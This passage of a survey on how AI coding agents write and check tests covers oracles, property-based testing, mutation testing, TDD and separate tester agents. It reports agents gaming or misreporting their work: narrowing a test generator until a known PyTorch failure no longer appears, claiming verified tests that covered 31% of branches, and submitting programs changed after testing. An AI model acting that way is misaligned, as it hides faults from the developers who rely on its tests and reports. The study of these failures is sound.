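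The models wrote 3,475 relations. After removing duplicates, two of the researchers checked each remaining relation by hand and kept it only if both agreed that it applied to the library.

| Model | Relations written | Distinct and applicable |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 1,149 | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,246 | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,080 | 77.3% |
| All three | 3,475 | 77.3% |

The share ranged from 68% to 90% across libraries. Duplicates counted as failures, so the percentages slightly understate how often the models were right. Of the 3,318 distinct relations, 81% were applicable.

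Some relations are nearly right but still unsuitable. In XML, a text format for structured data, the order of an element's attributes does not affect the meaning. But if the order changes in the input, a program may also write the attributes out in a different order, so a test that compares the output text would report a fault where there is none.

Turning an applicable relation into a working test was harder. The models wrote 12,351 test programs, of which 10,607 compiled and 6,228 passed a short trial. Nearly all the tests that failed the trial had crashed in more than one run in 10,000, which Qian and colleagues took as a sign of false alarms. They are probably right in most cases, but their rule also discards a correct test if many inputs trigger a fault in the library.

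Even when around 80% of relations are valid, most of the failures can be false alarms. Suppose an agent writes 100 relations for a program, 80 of them valid, and the program has a fault that violates five of the valid ones. If the program also violates all 20 invalid relations, there will be 25 failures, and only five of them (20%) will be real. Invalid relations can fail even on a correct program, while valid ones fail only when there is a fault, so the fewer faults a program has, the larger the share of false alarms.

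Older models produced weaker relations. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) asked experts to score relations for a self-driving car's parking function. GPT-3.5's relations averaged 3.2 out of 5 for correctness and GPT-4's averaged 3.4, though there were only five relations from each model. One of GPT-4's relations required the car to reach the same final position in rain or snow as in clear weather.

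In some fields, testers can use relations that have been mathematically proven. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that optimisation has many of them. For example, if a program finds the cheapest way to make deliveries with at most ten vans, allowing an eleventh cannot raise the minimum cost, because the company can leave it parked. If the program's outputs violate such a relation, the program has a fault, provided that the test applies the relation correctly.

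*Properties with Holes* (2026) describes another way to reduce guessing when testing systems that process large amounts of data. A developer starts with a template based on a general textbook principle and fills in the details for a particular function. Seven templates yielded 207 properties, which exposed 17 previously unknown bugs in the latest releases of Spark and Flink. Checking one template carefully and reusing it many times is much less work than checking hundreds of unrelated properties written by a model.

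### Choosing the inputs

A correct relation can't reveal a bug if the generator never produces an input that makes the program violate it. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents write property-based tests, gives the example of a sorting function that fails when a list contains duplicates. If a generator draws ten numbers uniformly from a range of a million, the chance of any duplicate is about 0.0045%. If it draws them from 0 to 9, the chance is 99.96%, so a test of the same property is likely to find the bug.

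Even the version of the doubling relation for t ≤ 50 exposes the faulty discount program only when t is exactly 50. Random draws can easily miss that value, just as they can miss $100 when a tester compares two versions, so adding 50 by hand is safer.

The best tests in the study by Naziri and colleagues had carefully designed inputs. One PostgreSQL test checked a function that picks a particular row from a group. The agent's generator drew the sorting values from only five numbers and an empty value, so rows would often tie. The test then failed on a table with two tied rows. A cronie test had to determine whether cronie read a certain line as a setting or as a job, which cronie never reports. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so the agent's test wrote 1,000 and then added the line. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as a setting.

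A generator can also be too broad, producing inputs that the program was never meant to accept. A failure on such an input may be a false alarm. The prompt for Anthropic's agent therefore tells it to miss some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones. This reduces false alarms but can hide faults. For example, the PostgreSQL test discards any query that the database rejects, so it cannot detect when the database rejects a valid query.

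Specialised fuzzing tools were better at reaching unusual parts of some programs. Over 12 hours, the agent's tests reached 73% to 85% as many branches of the two compilers and PostgreSQL as the best specialised tool did, although the agent targeted only 30 features in each program. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with a fuzzing tool supplying the inputs and a language model supplying the properties.

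An agent can also easily make a failing test pass by changing the inputs. While testing a PyTorch function called `ifftshift`, the agent found and reported a failure for calls that gave the function no dimensions to rearrange. The final version of its test no longer generated such calls, so anyone who ran that test without reading the report would have seen it pass. Narrowing a generator until the failures stop has the same effect as changing an expected output to match the program, and it may be harder to notice because the property still looks correct. An agent can also avoid a known bug by choosing a relation that the bug does not affect.

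## Do agents use these techniques well when asked?

Agents mostly don't use these techniques well when asked. They tend to write ordinary tests and add a superficial version of the technique. In one large experiment, most instructions that named a technique led to worse results than giving no testing instructions. The better results in earlier sections came from systems that did more than name a technique. For example, Anthropic's property-testing agent had a detailed prompt, and Meta's ACH ran every new test on both the original code and a mutant.

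### What do agents write by default?

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. For each test file, they searched the lines the agent had added for assertions and assigned the file to one of eight categories. The examples below apply these categories to the discount program.

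| Category | Strength | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | Weak | Call price(200) and ignore the result |
| Existence only | Weak | Check that price(200) returns something |
| True-or-false check only | Weak | Check that `is_discounted(200)` is true |
| Mock check only | Weak | Check that the program called a stand-in for the payment service |
| Snapshot only | Weak | Compare an invoice with a saved copy |
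| Value | Strong | Check that price(200) equals 180 |
| Error, type or containment | Strong | Check that price(-5) raises an error |
| Two or more kinds of strong check | Strong | Both of the last two |

Only 19.8% of the 86,156 sets of added lines contained a strong oracle. This figure understates how often the agents' test files contain one, because an agent that edits an existing file may leave strong assertions in place without adding any. Among new files, which are a fairer measure, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Current versions of these agents may do better.

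"Strong" describes only the form of the check. The discount agent's test that price(100) equals 90 counts as strong, even though 90 is the wrong price.

Agents look much better when assertions are counted instead of files. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) classed 85.4% of the assertions in agents' Python tests as strong, compared with 88.1% for human developers. Files with no assertions don't affect these percentages, but they count against agents in the figures from Banik and colleagues.

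Human tests are not a very high standard either. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of an agent's involvement with 95,759 that did not, all from 391 Java repositories. For changes of similar size in the same repository, the odds that new tests had an oracle were 1.71 times as high when an agent had taken part. In the 95 repositories they could build, the researchers detected no difference in how much of the changed production code the tests ran.

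Agents seem to rely more on *mocks*, which are stand-ins that replace part of a program and give prearranged answers. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) covers more than 1.2 million commits, or saved sets of changes, from 2025. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents added mocks in 36% of the commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for other authors. Mocks are often useful, for example to test a payment without charging a real credit card. But the agent chooses the prearranged answers, so if it misunderstands how the payment service behaves, its mock will be wrong in the same way.

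### Do an agent's own tests improve its code?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The models used a simple agent program that let them run any shell command, and the prompt briefly advised testing edge cases. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the issues and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

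This comparison doesn't show whether tests help, because the models differ in other ways. So the researchers changed the prompt for four models and compared the results with the same models' original runs.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
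| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved issues is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction on nearly every issue and solved 27 that it had failed before, but it also failed 27 that it had solved before. Some of these results would probably have changed on a second run with the original prompt.

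Tests may still help a little. Both models that the researchers discouraged from writing tests solved fewer issues, and the 95% interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could run the project's existing tests under every prompt, so the experiment measures what new tests add to a project that already has some. New tests might add more in a project that has none.

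The effect may also be small because of what the test files contain. For every model with enough test files to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such statements and 5 assertions for each issue it solved. Printing the result of price(100) can help an agent understand the program, but the agent must still decide whether the result is right. A later run of the file will also not report a failure if the price changes.

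Self-written tests can also make the code worse. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a program and ten tests from the same description. If a test failed, the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output, and revised the program. They repeated the experiment with the benchmark's own tests instead. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved after up to two revisions.

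| Model | First attempt | Revised with the benchmark's tests | Revised with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |

All four models improved with correct tests and got worse with tests they wrote themselves. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs on HumanEval were right, but one wrong test is enough to make a correct program fail. If errors were independent, only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of its sets of ten tests would be entirely correct. The actual share was 59%, because the errors clustered on particular problems.

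The researchers found that this creates a bias on easy problems, where a failed test is more likely to mean that the test is wrong than that the program is. About 34% of GPT-4o's HumanEval programs were correct but failed at least one of its own tests, while only 10% were faulty and failed. More than three quarters of the failures were therefore false alarms, and each one prompted the model to revise a correct program.

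On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, more of the programs were faulty, so a larger share of the test failures reflected real bugs. GPT-4o's success rate there rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only that its program was wrong, without the expected outputs. The other three models did not improve overall.

The researchers also tried hiding the expected outputs and test results and showing the model only the values of the program's variables during execution. With this feedback, all four models improved on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points after two rounds. This may partly explain why agents print so many values, since printing a value doesn't require an expected output that could be wrong. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones probably write more accurate tests, but the bias will remain wherever a model's tests are wrong more often than its programs.

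### An experiment with 30 sets of instructions

An experiment from September 2026 tested what happens when a user names a technique in the prompt. The experimenter asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to implement the Zstd compression format in Rust. Most of the 26 prompt conditions added the name of a testing technique, a testing library or a tool for mathematical proof, while one added nothing and one added only "Make no mistakes". Four further conditions gave the agent a *skill*, a file of instructions that it can open when needed. Each of the 30 conditions had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at extra-high effort, for a total of 4,800 runs. The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

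No condition did far better than the rest, and the one with no added instructions beat most of the others. The experimenter then reviewed the agents' work and found that they had rarely used the techniques properly.

Differential testing had the third-worst score. In 135 of its 160 runs, the agent did something that resembled differential testing, but no agent wrote two full implementations to compare. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, the agents tended to write the same code twice, with the same bug in both versions. Programs that a model writes in separate conversations already share many mistakes, and here the agent usually wrote both versions in a single conversation.

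Agents told to use mutation testing mostly wrote normal tests and then changed a few things by hand. Real mutation testing was rare.

The agents found some good metamorphic relations. For example, Zstd data can contain sections that a decoder must skip, so inserting one at a suitable point should not change the decoded output. But the agents rarely made mistakes in the parts of the program that these relations checked, so an agent can choose a valid relation, implement it correctly and still learn very little from it.

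Agents told to use fuzzing mostly sent random bytes, which are almost never valid Zstd data, so the program kept rejecting them in the same few places. Agents generated random inputs with a valid structure in only 10 of the 160 runs, and they found real bugs in half of those. The sample is small, but it suggests that fuzzing works well when the agent builds suitable inputs.

Property-based testing had similar problems. All 160 agents told to use the QuickCheck library did so, but 63 checked only one property. Agents using proptest, another library, scored well above average. Their tests were also mostly weak, but proptest simplifies failing inputs, which sometimes helped them find a bug.

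The proof tools did little to improve the code, because the agents proved things that didn't matter. Verus can prove that Rust code meets its specification, but the agents used it to prove abstract statements about Zstd. Some of their proofs were *vacuous*, meaning that the conclusion repeated the assumptions. One assumed that three numbers were above zero and no greater than a limit, and concluded the same thing.

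Even a sensible proof is no use if the program does something else. At one point, a Zstd program has to calculate `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`, where `<< 8` multiplies by 256 and `0x7F00` is 32,512. Many agents wrote `|` in place of the last `+`. This operator combines the binary digits of two numbers without carrying, so if the bytes are 0 and 1, the result is 32,512 instead of 32,768. Some agents used a solver to prove properties of the correct calculation and then wrote the wrong operator in the program.

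### The test that read the same backwards

Agents were quite good at identifying the risky parts of Zstd. One is bit order, because some data must be read in the reverse of the order it was written. In one run, the agent identified this risk, worked out the result separately, audited its code and wrote a relevant test, but its program still had the order backwards.

The agent knew what to test but chose a palindrome as the input, so the test missed the mistake. The bits 1001 are the same in either direction, so a correct program and one that reverses the order give the same result. The bits 1000 would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, testing the discount program at $50 and $200 doesn't reveal its fault, because the correct and faulty versions agree at those amounts.

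A similar problem affected a feature that splits compressed data into four streams and uses a small table to locate them. Several agents tested it with four identical streams, which made it hard to notice if the program mixed them up. Agents told to use Verus wrote a test for this feature in 89 of 160 runs, the same rate as agents with no added instructions. However, their tests were more likely to be too easy or to expect the wrong output.

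Audits did not reliably fix such mistakes. Of the 160 agents told to audit their code afterwards, 152 did so, and 151 reported an issue and changed something. Most audited in the same conversation and often repeated their earlier mistake. Another 42 runs used a separate agent for the audit and scored worse than the others. The separate audits may not have caused this, since agents may have asked for help when the work was already going badly. Overall, auditing had the best score at extra-high effort but a below-average score at medium effort, and it cost considerably more.

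A short skill that the experimenter wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest overall. It told the agent to list likely mistakes and alternative interpretations before writing any code, then find a check that would give different results for each. This is good advice when the code and its tests could share a misreading. An agent that listed both meanings of "over $100" would see that it needed to find out the price at exactly $100. But agents didn't always follow the skill. It recommends asymmetric examples, yet the agent in the palindrome run was using it. Agents also almost never followed its advice to work out risky results again in a fresh conversation.

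### How much does the ranking mean?

The experimenter warned against drawing firm conclusions from the ranking of the conditions. For example, agents scored slightly higher when told "Make no mistakes" than when given no added instructions, but they behaved the same way in both conditions, so the difference was probably luck.

By a rough calculation, chance alone can produce large differences between equally good conditions. If half of all runs passed, the standard error of a score from 80 runs would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 5.6 percentage points. The best and worst of 30 such conditions would then typically differ by about four standard errors, or 23 points. Combining the two effort levels reduces this gap only to about 16 points.

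Scores can also hide what the agents did. One popular testing skill scored almost as well as no instructions. But in 7 of its 160 runs the agent never opened the skill, and in another 9 it opened the skill late. All 16 of those runs passed every hidden test. The agents that the skill influenced scored below average.

These results come from one task and one model. Zstd also has an unusually precise specification, so the experiment provides little evidence about vague requests. The counts of what agents did are stronger evidence than the ranking. None of the 160 agents told to use differential testing wrote a second full implementation, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

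### Does it help to write the tests first?

In *test-driven development*, a programmer writes a small test, watches it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, tidies the code, and repeats. This might keep tests from copying the code, because at first there is no code to copy. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests detected more faults when the model wrote them without seeing the program.

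But an agent can misread the requirement before it writes either the test or the code. The discount agent could first write a test that price(100) equals 90, see it fail because the function does not exist yet, write `total >= 100`, and see the test pass. The code would then charge the wrong price even though the agent had followed the procedure perfectly.

In the Zstd experiment, agents told to use test-driven development scored below average. Of these 160 agents, 67 had a failing test before they had written much of the program, compared with none of the 160 given no instructions. They also wrote about twice as many tests. Yet they failed the hidden test of the four streams more often, and their own tests of that feature were more likely to avoid the hard cases. This may be because a programmer who has not yet written the code does not know which parts will be difficult.

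*TDD inside the agent loop*, an August 2026 article in a series by staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a smaller trial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for three tasks, with and without instructions to use test-driven development. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the programs without being told which were which, and more often placed those written without the instructions higher. Mutation scores were similar for the two groups.

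| Task | Mutation scores without test-driven development | Mutation scores with it | Tokens used with it, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.6%, 92.3% | 93.6%, 93.2% | 8.5 times |
| Medium | 84.2%, 89.6% | 81.0%, 77.3%, 90.2%, 81.1% | 3.0 times |
| Large | 86.9%, 89.4% | 85.6%, 85.2% | 4.9 times |

The token counts overstate the difference in price because they include text that the model reread cheaply from a cache. The trial had too few programs to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

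The study's examples are more informative than its averages. Some tests in the test-driven runs computed the "expected" answer by rerunning the program's own code, so they could hardly fail. In the medium task, one program added an employee count to a dollar total, and a test required this result. At least three other programs, including one written without test-driven development, confused the same two quantities. Agents also sometimes skipped the step where a new test should fail, or wrote so much code that the next test passed immediately.

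In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) report that telling a model to use test-driven development can do harm. They gave a small open model 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. With the ordinary prompt, its patches broke 6.1% of previously passing tests. With instructions to use test-driven development, its patches broke 9.9%. When those instructions came with a file listing the tests related to each part of the code, the figure fell to 1.8%.

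This difference depends on very few patches. With the instructions alone, four patches broke every test in their tasks, accounting for 683 of the 799 broken tests. In each of the three conditions, 25 or 26 patches broke at least one test. Telling an agent which tests to run may help more than describing a procedure, but this experiment is only weak evidence for that.

Some evidence favours writing tests first. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests before code and then revises both. A single round improved pass rates slightly, and several rounds improved them further. The system did worse when it could revise only the code, presumably because some of its tests were wrong. Letting an agent revise its tests can therefore remove false oracles, but it also lets the agent change a correct test to match faulty code.

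### Naming a technique and enforcing it

Some readers of the Zstd experiment objected that a prompt is the wrong way to introduce mutation testing, because an agent can ignore or reinterpret an instruction. It can't ignore a build that fails until a mutation tool reports a high enough score. The objection is a good one, because the experiment shows what agents do when a user names a technique. It is much weaker evidence of how useful the technique is when software carries it out.

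Voria and colleagues checked 6,541 agent commits against instructions that developers had written for agents in 268 repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never. The researchers suggest that some kinds of instruction need enforcement beyond the written text.

Coverage is a simple example of something software can check. In *SCATE*, Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) told Google's Gemini CLI to maximise the coverage of a Java class. The agent reported that it had generated and verified the tests, but they covered only 31% of the branches. Gu and colleagues then added a separate program that measured coverage after each attempt and decided whether to continue, provide a deeper analysis of the code, or stop. Across their dataset, this raised branch coverage by 30.9% for Gemini CLI and by 5.9% for Claude Code.

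An agent that is made to follow a testing procedure must still interpret the results. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes software that guided agents through test-driven development of web applications. The software raised one model's accuracy from 67.8% to 84.6% but did not consistently help another, Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 had to interpret the test failures as well as write the code, and when it misread them, it made unnecessary repairs that used up the time for fixing real faults.

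A required mutation tool could have exposed the weakness of the palindrome as a test input. If the tool had created a mutant that reversed the order of the bits, the mutant would have survived, showing that the test needed a different input. But that result would not have shown which order was right. An agent that had misread the specification could have replaced the palindrome with 1000, recorded its program's wrong output as the expected result, and passed the build.

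## Is a separate testing agent independent?

A separate testing agent is only partly independent of the builder. If the tester works in a new conversation, it can't pick up the builder's mistakes by reading the builder's reasoning. One experiment found that such testers filled gaps in the builder's own tests. But both agents may misread the same sentence, and neither can check a rule that nobody wrote down. When they disagree, the tester may be wrong.

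### Independence in critical software

Safety-critical industries have long required someone other than the developer to check important software. *Definition of IV&V*, from Malaysia's government digital agency, Jabatan Digital Negara, describes independent verification and validation as checking by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Roughly, the checkers form their own understanding of the system, decide for themselves what to examine, and don't rely on the developer for their budget. IEEE 1012, a general verification standard whose current edition is IEEE (2025), includes the same three dimensions.

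DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires more independence where a failure would be worse. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, 33 of them "with independence", meaning someone who did not develop the item verifies it. If a failure would have only minor effects, 5 of 26 objectives need independence. Independent checking is expensive, and a 1993 volume from National Academies Press warns that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut it when they should be increasing it.

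A second agent costs much less than a second team but is not necessarily equivalent to one. Sion and April adapt the three dimensions of independence to agents. For technical independence, the tester must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may use a different model. For managerial independence, the builder must not start, configure or stop the tester. In place of financial independence, they ask that the tester's objective not depend on the builder's success.

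### What two agents may share

Four kinds of sharing matter most. The table shows how each could let the discount mistake through.

| What the agents share | How the mistake gets through | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The tester reads the builder's note that the discount starts at $100 | Start a new conversation without the builder's notes or tests |
| Underlying model | Both agents tend to read "over" as "at least" | Use another developer's model |
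| Information about the code | The tester sees `total >= 100` and expects a price of $90 | Show the tester only the specification and how to call the program |
| Incentive | The tester earns its reward when the tests pass, so it avoids awkward cases | Reward the tester for real faults found, with a penalty for false alarms |

Agents can be separate in one way but not in others. Many coding agents can start a helper agent in a new conversation, but the builder usually writes the helper's instructions. If the builder asks for tests of "the discount for orders of at least $100", it passes on its misreading, so the tester needs the shop's own sentence. The builder may also choose when to ask for help, which is one possible reason the runs with separate audits did worse in the Zstd experiment.

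How much a tester helps against a misreading depends on how often it makes the same one. Suppose that 10% of builders misread the discount rule, that a share r of testers then misread it in the same way, and that testers always read it correctly when the builder does. If the tester checks an order of exactly $100, the chance that the builder misread the rule after the tests have passed is

0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9).

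When one agent writes both the code and the tests from one reading, r is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. The chance falls to 5.3% if r is 0.5 and to 1.1% if r is 0.1. Using a new conversation for the tests removes one cause of a high r, but r may stay high if the sentence is easy to misread. Even models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

### The Sion and April experiment

Sion and April tested the effects of a new context and a different model, and registered their two main hypotheses before the main runs. They used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. One stores documents and takes payments, one books rooms, and one lends equipment. Sion and April wrote the first themselves, and had Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus write the other two. The services had 14, 17 and 15 *seeded faults*, 46 in all. Each fault was a small edit to a reference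 implementation, and the edited code passed a few visible tests but failed a larger hidden set.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, then had up to five rounds to revise its work. A tester in a new conversation then wrote further tests. In the two-stage conditions, the tester first wrote tests from the specification alone. After it saw the program, it could add tests but could not change the earlier ones. Testers that saw the program also received up to six mutants that their tests had missed.

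Sion and April ran each service five times, which gave every condition 230 chances to detect a fault. They ignored any test that failed on the reference implementation, so a tester could not gain credit by rejecting correct behaviour. The detection rates below are averages over the three services.

| Who wrote the tests | What the tester saw | Faults detected | False oracles | Detections out of 230, rescored |
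|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Everything | 85.1% | 0.6% | 196 |
| Claude tester | Specification | 90.6% | 1.9% | 216 |
| Claude tester | Specification and program | 93.7% | 1.0% | 219 |
| Claude tester | Specification, then program | 95.4% | 0.7% | 221 |
| GPT-5.5 tester | Specification, then program | 85.1% | 2.3% | 200 |

The first registered test compared the two-stage Claude tester with the builder, fault by fault. The tester did better on 11 faults, the builder on one, and they tied on 34. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 12 faults where they differed would occur about 0.6% of the time (26/4096). The second test compared the two-stage Claude and GPT-5.5 testers. Claude did better on 13 faults and GPT-5.5 on none (p = 0.0005, corrected for testing two hypotheses).

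The benefit varied between services. On equipment loans, the builder and every Claude tester found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. On room booking, the two-stage Claude tester found every fault, while the builder's tests found 84.7%.

In the documents service, each payment request carries an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The key should belong to the user. The builder's program handled this correctly, but the builder never tested it. One seeded fault tied the key to a single login session instead, and another did the same to the marker for the next page of results. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the two-stage Claude tester caught them in 6 of 10 chances.

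After the runs, Sion and April found that their harness, the software that ran the tests, wrongly called every test function without arguments. Some testers had written tests that take arguments so that one check can cover several inputs, and these failed on every program, including the reference. They made up 282 of the 323 tests by testers that the study had counted as invalid. The last two columns of the table show the results rescored to correct for this. After rescoring, the two-stage Claude tester beat the builder on 11 faults and GPT-5.5 on 10, and lost to neither on any fault. The rescoring was not part of the registered plan, but it used the same tests and required no new output from the models.

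### What the experiment cannot show

The builder's final programs passed all the visible and hidden tests in all 15 runs, so there was no sign of a shared misreading for a tester to catch and no faulty program for it to stop. The study measured how well each set of tests would protect correct code from later faults. This matters, but it concerns missing tests rather than a misread rule.

The first registered comparison also changed more than the context. The two-stage tester wrote tests in two rounds and saw surviving mutants, while the builder did neither. The tester that saw only the specification is a fairer comparison. It also beat the builder, at 90.6%, but testing was its only job, and a builder told to spend as much effort on tests might have improved too.

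The study tested only one model from each provider, so the GPT-5.5 result could reflect either the change of provider or the ability of that particular model. GPT-5.5 also used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with 126,000 for the two-stage Claude tester. The result is a reason to choose a capable tester when the main problem is missing tests, but it provides no evidence about whether a different model would catch the builder's misreadings.

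### When the builder does make mistakes

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) uses 17 harder problems in finite element analysis, which predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The paper examines 249 runs in which an agent submitted a program that failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of these (28.5%), the program and the agent's checks shared an error or an untested assumption. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results. The program passed the agent's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

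Poor coverage was more common, at 73.1%, and one run could have both problems. Three language models classified the runs. They agreed completely on only 104 of the 249, and another model decided the rest, so the percentages are approximate. The results are still direct evidence that shared misreadings occur with current models, but they don't show how common these are among all runs.

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Both models received the specification, but they worked in separate conversations. The tester could run a compiled copy of the program but not read its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next and described any problems to the coder, and only it could approve the program.

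With Astra coding and Fable testing, 79 of 85 runs produced a correct program (92.9%). With the roles reversed, 75 did (88.2%). Working alone, Astra succeeded in 82.4% of runs and Fable in 87.1%. But the single models had one attempt and could not run code, while the pairs could run and revise their programs many times, so some of the gain would probably have come without a separate tester. Hamdi and colleagues describe the result as exploratory and recommend a comparison with equal computing budgets.

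One run shows how a tester can add new information. Fable's program for a stretchy material matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and checked whether moving the whole boundary by the same amount moved the interior with it. The program failed this check, and Fable traced the failure to an incorrect derivative. Astra's expected result came from physics, so the program's mistake could not affect it.

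Skill at writing code is a poor guide to skill at writing tests. When the models worked without running code, Fable wrote the best code, but on average only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of Astra's.

### Should the tester see the code?

An early study seemed to support showing a model its own code. Xiong, Guo and Chen (2024), in *The Program Testing Ability of Large Language Models for Code*, asked models to write tests for HumanEval+ problems with different programs in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of tests that a correct program passes.

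| Program in the prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.5 | 86.9 |
| Written by four small models | 59.2 | 68.1 |
| Correct program | 71.0 | 76.4 |
| None | 66.3 | 73.5 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that writing a program first helps a model reason about the problem. That may be true, but the comparison with other models' programs is misleading because most of those programs were wrong. The best of the four small models solved only 15% of the problems. GPT-3.5-turbo's tests were also less accurate when its own program was faulty (68.5% compared with 75.4%). An accurate test also doesn't necessarily detect any faults.

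Later work measured fault detection directly. Tests written after faulty code caught 14% of faults, while tests written from the description alone caught 25%. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) looked for a way to hide the code when no written specification exists. They had a model read 318 Java methods with real bugs and describe what each method's developer probably intended. The model then wrote tests from a prompt that contained this description instead of the method's code.

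Replacing the code in the prompt with a description reduced the number of fault-enforcing tests and increased the number that exposed bugs. Adding the description while leaving the code in the prompt made no meaningful difference. In one example, a method should have treated two pieces of text as equal if they had the same characters, even if Java stored them as different types. The model wrote a test that required the wrong answer when the prompt included the buggy code, but wrote one that exposed the bug when given only the description.

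Konstantinou and colleagues found that summarising the code in English did not help. Zhao and colleagues may have got a different result because they warned the model that the code might be wrong and asked what the code was meant to do. A description written from faulty code can still repeat the fault, so an original specification is better if there is one.

Hiding the code can also help a tester notice what the specification leaves open. Sion and April deliberately left five points undecided in the documents service, including whether an idempotency key may be empty. Claude testers that began with only the specification raised this question in 8 of 10 runs. Neither the builder nor the testers that saw the program from the start ever raised it. This may be because a program has to do something with an empty key, so a tester that reads the code finds an answer and doesn't notice the question.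 Hiding the code is not always enough, since GPT-5.5 also began with only the specification and never raised the question.

The testers that saw the program from the start detected slightly more faults than those that saw only the specification, but the program was always correct, so copying its behaviour did no harm. The two-stage design is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows whether the program is correct. In the main results, its specification-only tests found 27 faults that the later tests missed, the later tests found 7 that the specification-only tests missed, and both found the other 186. The later tests can still repeat a mistake in the code, so their expected outputs should also come from the specification.

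The tester also needs the program to stay unchanged during testing. *WebAnything* (2026) describes agents that recreate websites. A verifier in a separate context examines a frozen version of the recreated site and cannot edit it. Hamdi and colleagues found 15 failed runs in which the agent changed its program after testing and submitted the new version without checking it.

Even a testing agent that reads the specification perfectly cannot find a rule that is missing from it. Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026), in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, describe a system at their company, HireNimbus. One agent writes code from a detailed specification, and another writes tests from the same specification without seeing the code. The company used the system to add payments to an app for homeowners. The code passed its tests after two rounds, but it ignored deposits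 that customers had paid outside the payment service and applied discounts incorrectly to the final bill. The specification omitted both rules, so the tests did not cover them. This is a company's report on its own product, with no comparison group, but the failure is easy to understand. In the earlier notation, the error was a mismatch between R, what the company wanted, and S, what it had written.

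### Can a group of agents find the right output?

Instead of relying on one tester, a system can have several agents discuss each expected output. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, describe such a system. It receives a function's description and a set of inputs, and works as follows:

1. A model proposes an expected output for each input.
2. Four agents review the proposals. One focuses on the written requirements, one on edge cases, one on the function's general purpose, and one on the steps of a likely algorithm.
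3. Another agent combines their answers.
4. A model writes a program from the description, and Nexus runs the proposed tests on it.
5. If a test fails, a model sees the program and the error and rewrites the test. Nexus repeats this up to five times.

On HumanEval, the discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's expected outputs from 80.2% to 91.7%, and running them against the program raised it to 93.7%. On TestEval, another benchmark, the discussion raised accuracy only from 55.2% to 59.1%, but the last two steps raised it to 80.9%.

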